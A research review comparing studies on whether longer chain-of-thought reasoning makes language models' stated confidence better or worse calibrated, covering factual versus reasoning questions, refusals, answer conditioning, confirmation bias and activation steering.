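Researchers who have asked models for their confidence after shorter and longer thought have reached contradictory conclusions. Some report that longer thought makes stated confidence more accurate, others report that it makes models overconfident, and some find both effects in the same models.

The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. The researchers asked for confidence in different things, and some used factual questions while others used questions that require reasoning. They measured a model's doubt by a percentage, a numerical range or a refusal to answer. Only some controlled how long the model thought.

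### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The most favorable evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge. The other four contain mathematical and non-mathematical questions from two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC, which they attribute to hints in the multiple-choice format.

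Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary model, and R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate long chains of thought, come from the same base model. On TriviaQA they got 72% and 73% right, but the ECE was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The ordinary model gave 85% or 95% confidence to more than four fifths of its answers. The reasoning model used a wider range, although it rarely went below 55%. Higher accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, because on NonambigQA the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 7 percentage points less often than its ordinary counterpart, yet its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher.

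Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence while thinking, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them start. This could have given those models an unfair advantage, but the results held when the ordinary models got a similar two-step prompt. A bigger problem is that a preprint of the paper gives identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every set of questions. If one row is a copying error, it casts doubt on six of the 36 comparisons and on the size of the difference between Qwen3 with thinking on and off, which would otherwise be the cleanest comparison.

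### Cutting a chain short and drawing it out

Yoon and colleagues also varied the length of thought within a single model. They cut off finished chains of thought at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. Every question appears at every cut, so the longer cuts don't have a larger share of hard questions. They used only the two factual datasets, where thinking improves accuracy only slightly. The table compares R1-Distill-Qwen with no thinking and with its full chain of thought.

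| | TriviaQA, no thinking | TriviaQA, full chain | NonambigQA, no thinking | NonambigQA, full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.697 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.491 |
| ECE | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.359 | 0.195 |
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.782 | 0.618 | 0.749 |

Accuracy rose by about 0.03 on both sets. For an overconfident model, this alone would lower the expected calibration error (ECE) by about the same amount, but the ECE fell by 0.108 and 0.164. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes in the model's stated confidence.

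In most of the reasoning models, the measures improved steadily along the chain. This suggests that their poor calibration with no chain at all isn't just an artifact of seldom meeting that situation in training, which would produce a single jump after the first cut. The ordinary models showed no such trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning and worse by the end.

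Ordinary models could still benefit from a different kind of reasoning. The researchers showed three of them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking and asked them to reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. All three models improved on both factual sets. They might simply have copied the cautious tone of the examples, which would lower their numbers and so reduce the ECE. But that would not explain why AUROC rose in all six comparisons. Since nobody changed the models' weights, this is good evidence that deliberation can improve stated confidence without any special training. (Removing the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains undid much of the benefit.)

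Finally, the researchers added the word "Wait," whenever a reasoning model's chain of thought ended, to make the model continue. This brought no reliable further gain. Thinking seems to improve stated confidence only up to about the point where the model would have stopped by itself.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a claim

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence based on how much evidence there is and how well experts agree. They hid the labels and had language models guess them. They gave one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

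Without thinking, the model chose the right label 41.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens of thinking, or ten more statements out of 300, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. The model also tended to choose higher labels as it thought longer. Lacombe and colleagues scored the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and report that the model was 6% overconfident with no thinking and 21.3% overconfident with 384 tokens. They repeated the test with an international cancer agency's ratings of how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer. Overconfidence on that test rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

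These percentages measure how far the model's average label was above the experts' average, not the difference between two probabilities. The paper doesn't specify what they are percentages of. Even if they are percentages of the whole scale from 0 to 3, the increase on climate statements is less than half of one step.

What Gemini was predicting matters more than the size of the shift. When it chose "high", it was estimating how strong the experts considered the evidence. It might have been very unsure of that estimate, but it wasn't asked how sure it was. A test of calibration would have compared its stated probability that the chosen label was right with its actual accuracy of 41.7%. The experiment shows that a few hundred tokens of thought made Gemini overrate the strength of scientific evidence. This bias is a real problem for someone asking about climate or cancer, but it is in the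 model's answers and not in its confidence in them, so it doesn't contradict what Yoon and colleagues found.

With web search, the same model's accuracy on the climate labels rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues concluded that access to evidence matters more than depth of reasoning. But the IPCC publishes its reports online with the label at the end of each statement, so the model may have found the answers there.

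The target of a model's stated confidence can also change depending on whether the model is asked before or after it thinks. *CALIBER* treats confidence before thinking as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, its best estimate is 60% every time. Afterwards, it can inspect its answer and may be able to tell the six correct attempts from the four incorrect ones.

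*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering in closed and open models, using 1,800 questions in each subject area. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and better at predicting correctness in nearly all settings, but mostly by a small margin. The largest gains were in mathematics. Some of this gain would appear even if both reports were as good as they could be, because only the later report is made when the answer already exists. The cut-off experiment avoids this problem because the model rated an answer it had just given at every cut.

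### More effort and higher numbers

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models how confident they were in their own answers, so a difference in target can't account for their results. They set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to low, medium or high. They write in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". But averaged over the two models and five sets of questions, accuracy and calibration both improved with more effort.

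The average combines sets with different results. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more.

Confidence probably went up on GPQA too. If the two figures for GPQA are percentage points, and the models were overconfident throughout, then average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because the ECE fell by only 5.5 points. Calibration improved because confidence rose less than accuracy did, whereas on SimpleQA confidence rose more than accuracy and calibration got worse. A tendency for confidence to rise with effort can therefore produce both results.

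Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort. On these questions, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. But when every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence. A model that raised its stated confidence by 7 points on every question would show the same increase, and it would look better calibrated on the questions it always got right. The finding shows that o3-mini became more confident in its errors. Testing whether its confidence also became less informative would require comparing the change on wrong answers with the change on right answers, and Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors.

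In another experiment, a fresh copy of the model read a finished chain of thought and judged how likely the original answer was to be right. With a neutral prompt, calibration got slightly worse on average. When the prompt asked for flaws in the reasoning, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, particularly on SimpleQA. This resembles the difference Koriat and colleagues found between people who wrote a reason for their answer and people who wrote one against it. The same doubt applies, since asking for flaws may just lead the model to lower all its numbers. Claude's confidence instead rose after it read its own chain, and the share of answers it rated between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

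### Questions of fact and questions of reasoning

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model, those trained to imitate long chains of thought and those trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. On mathematics, science and logic puzzles, both kinds were better calibrated than the ordinary models, and those with reinforcement learning usually did best. But on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another set of factual questions, the smaller imitating models were worse calibrated than the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

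Yoon and colleagues used some of the same models and found large improvements in stated confidence on factual questions. This conflicts with the conclusion that thinking improves stated confidence for reasoning but worsens it for facts. The table shows how the figures changed from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in both studies.

| Questions | Measured by | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
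| TriviaQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 72% → 73% | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 52% → 49% | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| FreshQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 35% → 36% | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5% → 7% | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Zeng and colleagues | 39% → 63% | 0.41 → 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
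| AIME (mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 10% → 66% | 0.75 → 0.24 | 0.70 → 0.81 |

Of the four factual sets, ECE improved on the two where the models were right about half the time or more, and got worse on the two where they were mostly wrong and thinking didn't help. AIME started out nearly as hard as SimpleQA, but the reasoning model could work out the AIME answers. Whether ECE improves thus seems to depend less on whether a question is factual than on whether the model has, or can produce, what it needs to answer it. This pattern comes from only six sets in two studies with different prompts, so it needs a direct test.

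The results were more favorable for AUROC, which rose on five of the six sets and stayed about the same on SimpleQA. On FreshQA, discrimination (AUROC) improved even though calibration (ECE) got worse.

ECE on AIME fell sharply only because the reasoning model solved many more problems than the ordinary model, and its confidence was slightly higher. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning model. On the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both models tried to answer, the same calculation gives about 77% and 82%, although both were right only about 17% of the time.

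Yoon and colleagues compared the same two models as Zeng and colleagues but found the opposite difference in confidence. On TriviaQA, confidence was about 85% for the ordinary model and at most 77% for the reasoning model. The studies' different questions are a more likely cause than their different prompts, although nobody has run both sets of questions with both prompts. Yoon and colleagues offered ten labeled levels of confidence, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. But when Yoon and colleagues also tried plain numbers, reasoning models were still better calibrated.

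Model size also matters. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the models in the table, and even on SimpleQA it was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515. On the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both models attempted, R1 was right more often (34.6% against 27.5%) and less confident (about 66% against 77%). Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size.

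### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Zeng and colleagues counted how often this happened on the two factual sets together.

| | Ordinary model | Trained to imitate long chains | With reinforcement learning for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

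The reasoning models almost never declined to answer. This makes it harder to compare calibration, because Zeng and colleagues calculated the ECE only from questions that a model tried to answer. The questions an ordinary model finds hardest don't affect its score if it skips them, but they count against a reasoning model that guesses.

Comparing only the questions that all models of a given size had attempted corrects for this. The smaller reasoning models were still worse calibrated on these questions. At 32 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model, 0.640 for the imitating model and 0.600 for the one with reinforcement learning, so the gap between the ordinary model and the last of these nearly disappeared. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the 32-billion imitating model was right 3.7% of the time with an average confidence of about 75%, so "I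 don't know" would have been a much more honest answer.

DeepSeek-R1's percentages were better calibrated than V3's, but it declined to answer far less often, so the comparison depends on whether one looks at percentages or refusals. When R1 attempted questions that V3 had skipped, it was right 11.4% of the time and stated about 49% confidence. That is still badly overconfident, but 49% is a clearer warning to the reader than 75%. In principle, a model that answers everything and writes "10%" beside its guesses is no less honest than one that declines. The smaller models, however, gave up refusing without lowering their percentages to compensate.

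Long thought may not explain the missing refusals. The ordinary models had general training to behave as users want, which can include admitting ignorance, while the imitating models started from base models without that training. Reasoning models can still say "I don't know". Zeng and colleagues also point to an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined to answer more often than the ordinary GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

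### Hard questions and long chains

Zeng and colleagues also sorted the answers to their science questions by the length of the chain of thought. Models were less often right and less confident after longer chains. This result may be compatible with the experiments in which confidence rose with the thinking budget, because here the researchers observed the length instead of setting it, and models write long chains mainly when they find a question hard. The negative correlation might mean only that models are less sure of hard questions.

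A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Let $D$ be the difficulty of a question and $L$ the length of the chain, and suppose that difficulty lowers confidence while thinking raises it:

$$\text{confidence} = \alpha - \beta D + \gamma L$$

If length is proportional to difficulty, $L = \lambda D$, then a plot of confidence against length has the slope

$$\gamma - \frac{\beta}{\lambda},$$

which is negative whenever $\beta/\lambda$ is larger than $\gamma$. Suppose that every thousand tokens of thought add one percentage point of confidence. On an easy question, the model would start at 88%, think for 2,000 tokens and report 90%. On a hard one, it would start at 50%, think for 10,000 tokens and report 60%. In the plot, confidence falls by 3.75 points per thousand tokens, although thinking raised it on both questions.

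*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks with several correct solutions, such as finding every class timetable that meets a list of constraints, or every group of numbers in a set that adds up to a given total. Each model had to list all the solutions and state its confidence from 0 to 100, which was then compared with its recall, the share of the solutions it had found. Ordinary models typically found a few solutions and stated very high confidence. On the timetables, their average gap between confidence and recall was above 78 points. The gap was at least 18 points smaller for the reasoning models, and below 10 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. Longer chains went with lower confidence, but this result has the same problem as before, because the models themselves determined the length.

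Guan and colleagues then controlled for difficulty by comparing the same problems at different lengths of reasoning. They stopped the chains after set numbers of rounds of reflection and recorded the list and the confidence at each stop. With more rounds, recall rose and confidence fell. It makes sense for confidence to fall in this kind of task, since every new solution is evidence that the earlier list was incomplete. A model checking a single answer gets no such reminder. Even adding a sentence saying that there might be other solutions led ordinary models to find more of them and slightly reduced their overconfidence.

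Their measure depends on how a model understands the question. If it finds 5 of 20 timetables and writes "95%", it may mean that the five are valid, which could well be true. If it knows that its list is incomplete, it could reasonably write 0% for the chance of having found everything, or 25% for the share it has found. Because the measure compares stated confidence with recall, only the 25% answer scores well.

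Separating the chain lengths that researchers set from those they only observe removes one source of confusion, but experiments that set the length still give conflicting results. This is partly because they set it in different ways. Cutting a chain off halfway interrupts a longer argument, while a model with a low effort setting can keep its argument short from the start. Adding "Wait," makes the model continue past the point where it would have finished. These interventions may affect confidence differently even if they produce chains of the same length.

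Some of these results would fit the proposal that calibration first improves and then deteriorates as the budget grows. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue for it on the grounds that a model commits to an early guess and then gathers support for it. Their evidence is too weak to settle the matter. They used 47 trick questions and varied the budget for only one small model. They report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, but also that its ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so these figures can't all be right. The falling ECE also goes against the deterioration they argue for.

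### Results on newer models

Most of the experiments so far used models from 2024 and 2025. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested a later generation, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models 400 questions about statistics, such as the share of people in Germany who score extremely high on conscientiousness. For each question, they requested an estimate and a range that would contain the true value with 95% probability. They also varied the reasoning effort of nine models, usually over three levels.

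The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. With more effort, the models expressed less certainty by giving wider ranges relative to their estimates, but across all the models together, the ranges didn't contain the truth significantly more often. The choice of model mattered much more, with Claude Opus at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku at 9.5%. Producing a 95% range is harder than putting a percentage beside an answer, and we can't infer from these figures how well the same models would do on TriviaQA. But models near the frontier at the start of 2026 were still severely overconfident on this task, and higher effort settings didn't fix it.

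Comparing accuracy across levels of effort can also mislead when the share of questions a model answers changes. With a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens, DeepSeek's model used up its budget and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, and its median error on the rest was 5.9%. With 16,000 tokens it answered everything, and its median error was 24.2%. Hobor and colleagues point out that the questions it answered at low effort were probably the easier ones, so the fourfold rise in error doesn't show that thinking made the model less accurate. GPT-5.2 answered a fairly stable share of the questions, and its median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high.

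Web search, which had nearly solved the climate task, made the estimates worse overall. The researchers had calculated these statistics from raw data, and the exact numbers didn't appear in published sources. This supports the suspicion that the models in the climate task had found the labels through search.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, a more recent model, though others have since overtaken it. The researchers asked models for their confidence before and after each answer and sorted the errors by type. The models were most confident when they hallucinated, or presented something false as fact, averaging 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after. They were less confident when they lacked the necessary knowledge, often starting out unsure and becoming less sure after answering. They were least confident when their reasoning failed.

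These figures fit the split between SimpleQA and the reasoning tasks, but they suggest a different explanation for it from the one Mei and colleagues gave. The models' confidence in the invented facts was high before they began, and answering lowered it by only 8 points. A mistake in a proof or calculation can cause visible problems, such as a contradiction or two results that disagree. If a model has learned a false fact from its training data, thinking longer may not expose the error, because that thinking draws on the same data.

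## Why reasoning can push confidence up or down

Two chains of thought of the same length can contain very different text. The model may repeat a single argument for its first answer in one, while in the other it tries three answers and rejects two. We have to look at what the model writes to explain why confidence rises in some experiments and falls in others.

Not every change in confidence is a fault. Suppose a model gives the claim that a treaty dates from 1961 a probability of 60%. If it used its evidence perfectly, more thought might move that figure to 90% or to 30%, but the possible changes would average out to zero, because a reasoner who could foresee a rise should already have made it. If $p_t$ is the probability after $t$ steps of thought,

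$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at step } t\,] = p_t.$$

Confidence in whichever answer the model currently prefers, by contrast, can rise on average, because thinking gives the model a chance to switch to a better answer. If the model is calibrated, its accuracy rises by the same amount. A change in confidence is therefore suspicious when accuracy stays the same.

### How an answer becomes probable before the model writes it

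Damani and colleagues noticed that once a model settles on an answer in its chain of thought, it mostly copies that answer at the end, so the answer's words are very probable whether or not they are right. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning and study it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one of their examples, a model concludes that a 2-inch object is 3 inches long. The probability of "3 inches" rises as the chain converges on it and ends higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

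A little probability theory shows where the uncertainty goes. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and a chain of thought $r$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

After reasoning, the answer-token probability is $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $x$ and the one chain of reasoning $r$ that the model happened to write. If nearly every chain settles on some answer, this probability is close to 1 for nearly all of them, even when different chains reach different answers. The remaining uncertainty is about which chain the model will write, $P(r \mid x)$, and measuring it requires running the model again.

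Welch and colleagues tested four ordinary models with and without a chain of thought, and one model trained to reason. They scored each measure of confidence by how fast the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means a random one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell lists the results for direct answers, answers after a chain of thought, and the version trained to reason, in that order.

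| Questions | Answer-token probability | Self-report | Agreement among ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 → 0.120 | 0.709 → 0.314 → 0.538 | 0.525 → 0.264 → 0.223 |
| General knowledge | 0.525 → 0.241 → 0.110 | 0.465 → 0.441 → 0.190 | 0.436 → 0.478 → 0.502 |
| Expert-level subjects | 0.450 → 0.123 → 0.357 | 0.380 → 0.409 → 0.112 | 0.107 → 0.434 → 0.455 |
| Mathematics | 0.432 → 0.219 → 0.011 | 0.473 → 0.557 → 0.291 | 0.345 → 0.684 → 0.767 |

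On mathematics, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% with a chain of thought and to 80.3% in the reasoning-trained version, but the answer-token probability became almost useless for finding errors. Agreement became more useful on every task except pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy.

The token probabilities rose on both right and wrong answers. Adding the same amount to every probability would not change their order. The ordering presumably gets worse because the probabilities cluster near 1, where the small remaining differences are only weakly related to correctness.

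Token probabilities tended to be higher when the chain mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. Length wasn't the cause, since longer chains tended to have lower probabilities. To test whether the mentions were responsible, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 chains on the general-knowledge questions, replaced every mention of the final answer with a blank, and recalculated the probability of that same answer. The ordering score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the mentions were responsible on those questions. The comparison is less clean on mathematics, where random blanks also did a lot of damage, probably because they break up the calculation.

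Unlike the token probabilities, the self-reports didn't rise systematically with reasoning. To get them, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked whether it was confident, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Inflated token probabilities therefore don't prove that a model's stated confidence is inflated too.

But the result is limited evidence about written percentages. The prompt for the self-report contained the image, the question and the answer, but not the original chain of thought, so the model reported its confidence without seeing the text that might have inflated it. In the reasoning condition, the model wrote a new chain about how sure it was. The reasoning-trained version's self-reports also ranked the answers less well than the ordinary model's on all four sets, even though their expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same or lower.

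### Building a case for a first guess

A chain of thought has to end in an answer, so some convergence is unavoidable. This convergence becomes a bias if the model's initial preference determines which considerations it writes down. Something similar seems to happen when people explain a hypothesis and then find it more likely. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for this bias in three ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

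They used multiple-choice questions and took the probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_n$ that a model gave the $n$ options without any reasoning as its initial beliefs. They measured the strength of those beliefs by normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

This measure is 0 if the model assigns all its probability to one option and 1 if it finds all options equally likely. The researchers then compared the reasoning chains that followed strong and weak beliefs.

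The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B answering commonsense questions. When its initial belief was strong, the model wrote shorter chains, explained its favored answer more and ruled out the other options less. It also stated its conclusion more bluntly and was more likely to keep its initial answer. When that answer was confident but wrong, reasoning seldom corrected it.

This looks like confirmation bias, but a sensible reasoner would show some of the same pattern. It would have little reason to discuss the other options on an easy question, and its strong beliefs should survive more often than its weak ones. The confidently wrong answers are stronger evidence of bias, though a model that had learned a false fact, or never learned the true one, would also fail to correct them even if its search were unbiased.

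One of the comparisons comes closer to a test. Wan and colleagues expected reasoning to help more when the prompt supplied the relevant facts, because the model would have less opportunity to recall facts selectively. With the facts supplied, the accuracy gain from a chain of thought grew from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but shrank from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B. The prediction held for two of the three models, though none of these results involved stated confidence.

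Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave factual questions to 14 reasoning models. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", which makes an answer an indirect report of high confidence. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was switched from low to high reasoning effort, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

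In one reasoning chain, the model tried to recall when the scientific society AAAI had honored a certain researcher. It considered a few possibilities and gave up at low effort, but at high effort it began with "maybe in 2005" and later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. In between, it proposed checking the researcher's CV and referred to a list on the society's website. It had access to neither, so it gained no new evidence about the year.

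Zhao and colleagues also looked at where in the chain the wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The wrong answer therefore appeared earlier, as they describe it, but only as a fraction of the chain's length. The model's chains were more than eight times as long at high effort, so if the chains that ended in errors grew as much as the rest, the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens as at low effort.

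The share of the chain written after the first mention grew from about 54% to 83%, and the wrong answers recurred more often at high effort. In the vision-language experiment, repeating an answer made its words more probable whether or not it was right, so a model that keeps returning to "2005" may be more certain of it partly because of the repetition.

These examples don't show how often "maybe" becomes "fairly sure". We would also need to know how the wording changes when the answer is right. If the shift is larger on right answers than on wrong ones, the final "fairly sure" is useful despite the striking failures, but if the shift is the same on both, it doesn't help a reader judge whether the answer is right.

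Zhao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that longer thinking can't add information about many of these facts. The facts are arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday, so they can't be inferred from the question, and thinking only processes what a fixed model already contains. This limits the information available to the model, but longer thinking could still help it retrieve a fact it has stored. The argument is most useful where accuracy stays flat as thinking grows, because no gain in knowledge then justifies answering more questions.

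### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

If the first guess matters so much, it may be possible to read it from the model before the chain of thought starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five ordinary models, the largest of which had nine billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token, just before the chain began. They averaged these separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no" and took the difference:

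$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, the model should be more likely to end with "yes" the more closely its activations point in the direction $w$.

On questions about anachronisms, such as whether someone could have used an iPhone at Iwo Jima, the activations predicted the model's final answer, right or wrong, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every model. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on questions about whether an action is socially acceptable, and ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on the plausibility of statements about sports. On logic puzzles it was only 0.69 to 0.88. A chain of thought also tended to help most on these puzzles, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

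To test whether the early signal influences the answer as well as predicting it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model was writing, $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$, and checked whether its answers changed. Pushing towards the opposite answer flipped more answers than pushing equally hard in an unrelated direction. Some of the resulting chains are consistent with a model reasoning towards a conclusion it already has. In one, the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a false sentence about him plausible. In others, it gave correct premises and then drew a conclusion that contradicted them.

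However, many of the steered chains of reasoning were broken. The researchers had their automated judge label 200 of the flipped answers to check its consistency. On its first pass, it labeled 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, 47 as making a false case for the steered answer, and 40 as making a true case but reaching the wrong conclusion. The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

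The models often had an answer before they reasoned, but a different reasoning chain could still change it. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers seldom depended on it. But when the researchers inserted a chain that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

Cox and colleagues found a much weaker effect in gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model they tried and the same model that grew more certain of 2005 in Zhao and colleagues' example. Its early activations predicted its answer well only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought, although their steering method may not suit such models. If they are right, the growing certainty in Zhao and colleagues'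 example probably came from a guess that the model made while it was thinking. This connection is tentative because that example involved factual recall, while Cox and colleagues used yes-or-no tasks.

Hiremath and Hiremath express early commitment as a formal model, which they call hypothesis lock-in. The language model first draws a hypothesis $h_0$ and then writes a chain conditional on it. It takes its confidence from how consistently the chain supports $h_0$. Each new token is likely to agree with $h_0$, so expected confidence can't fall as the chain grows, while correctness depends only on $h_0$ and doesn't change. If the first hypothesis is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then after $B$ tokens

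$$\text{overconfidence}(B) = \text{average confidence}(B) - (1 - \varepsilon),$$

and this can only grow with $B$.

Lock-in was expected to produce the later, rising half of a U-shaped error curve. But across the four reasoning budgets, the reported ECE followed an inverted U, rising from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104, then falling to 0.050 and 0.015. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74% instead of staying flat, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.49 to about 0.25.

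The data barely test the model. The study had only 47 questions, its ECE figures are inconsistent, and the researchers could score just 574 of 1,368 responses because the rest lacked a usable answer or confidence level. They point out that a language model may be less likely to give a usable number when it is unsure, which would make the remaining responses look overconfident.

The paper cites a syllogism as a sign of lock-in because the model got it wrong with full confidence both without reasoning and after a little reasoning. But lock-in should happen within a single chain of reasoning, and these were separate runs, so the repeated error shows only that the model had a stable false belief.

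### How alternatives and hedges lower confidence

A chain of thought can also contain reasons to doubt the current answer. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, and they traced one model's confidence through a question whose answer is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model had the right answer throughout, but its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

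To find out which parts of a chain matter, the researchers took finished chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and removed one component at a time. In one version, they cut the passage where the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 deleted or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" while changing the rest as little as possible. In a third, GPT-4.1 removed the side paths (alternatives, corrections and backtracking) and kept only what directly supported the final answer. The researchers checked 100 examples of each version by hand and judged more than 90% of them satisfactory. The model then gave an answer and a confidence based on the edited chain.

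| Removed from the chain | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Assessment of own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Side paths | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| The whole chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in the three edited versions, so the differences in ECE come almost entirely from changes in stated confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on TriviaQA was about 77% with the original chain, 84% without hedges and 89% without side paths.

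On TriviaQA, the model was slightly worse calibrated with a reasoning chain that contained only support for the answer than with no chain, though its confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better. The supporting text evidently carried some information, but it raised confidence by more than that information justified.

Removing the hedges made calibration worse, as one would expect if words like "maybe" hold the numbers down. More surprisingly, it improved discrimination, from 0.782 to 0.837 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.784 on NonambigQA, so the model didn't need the hedges to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Without them, it wrote either 95% or 65% on almost every TriviaQA question, and the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers generally wrong.

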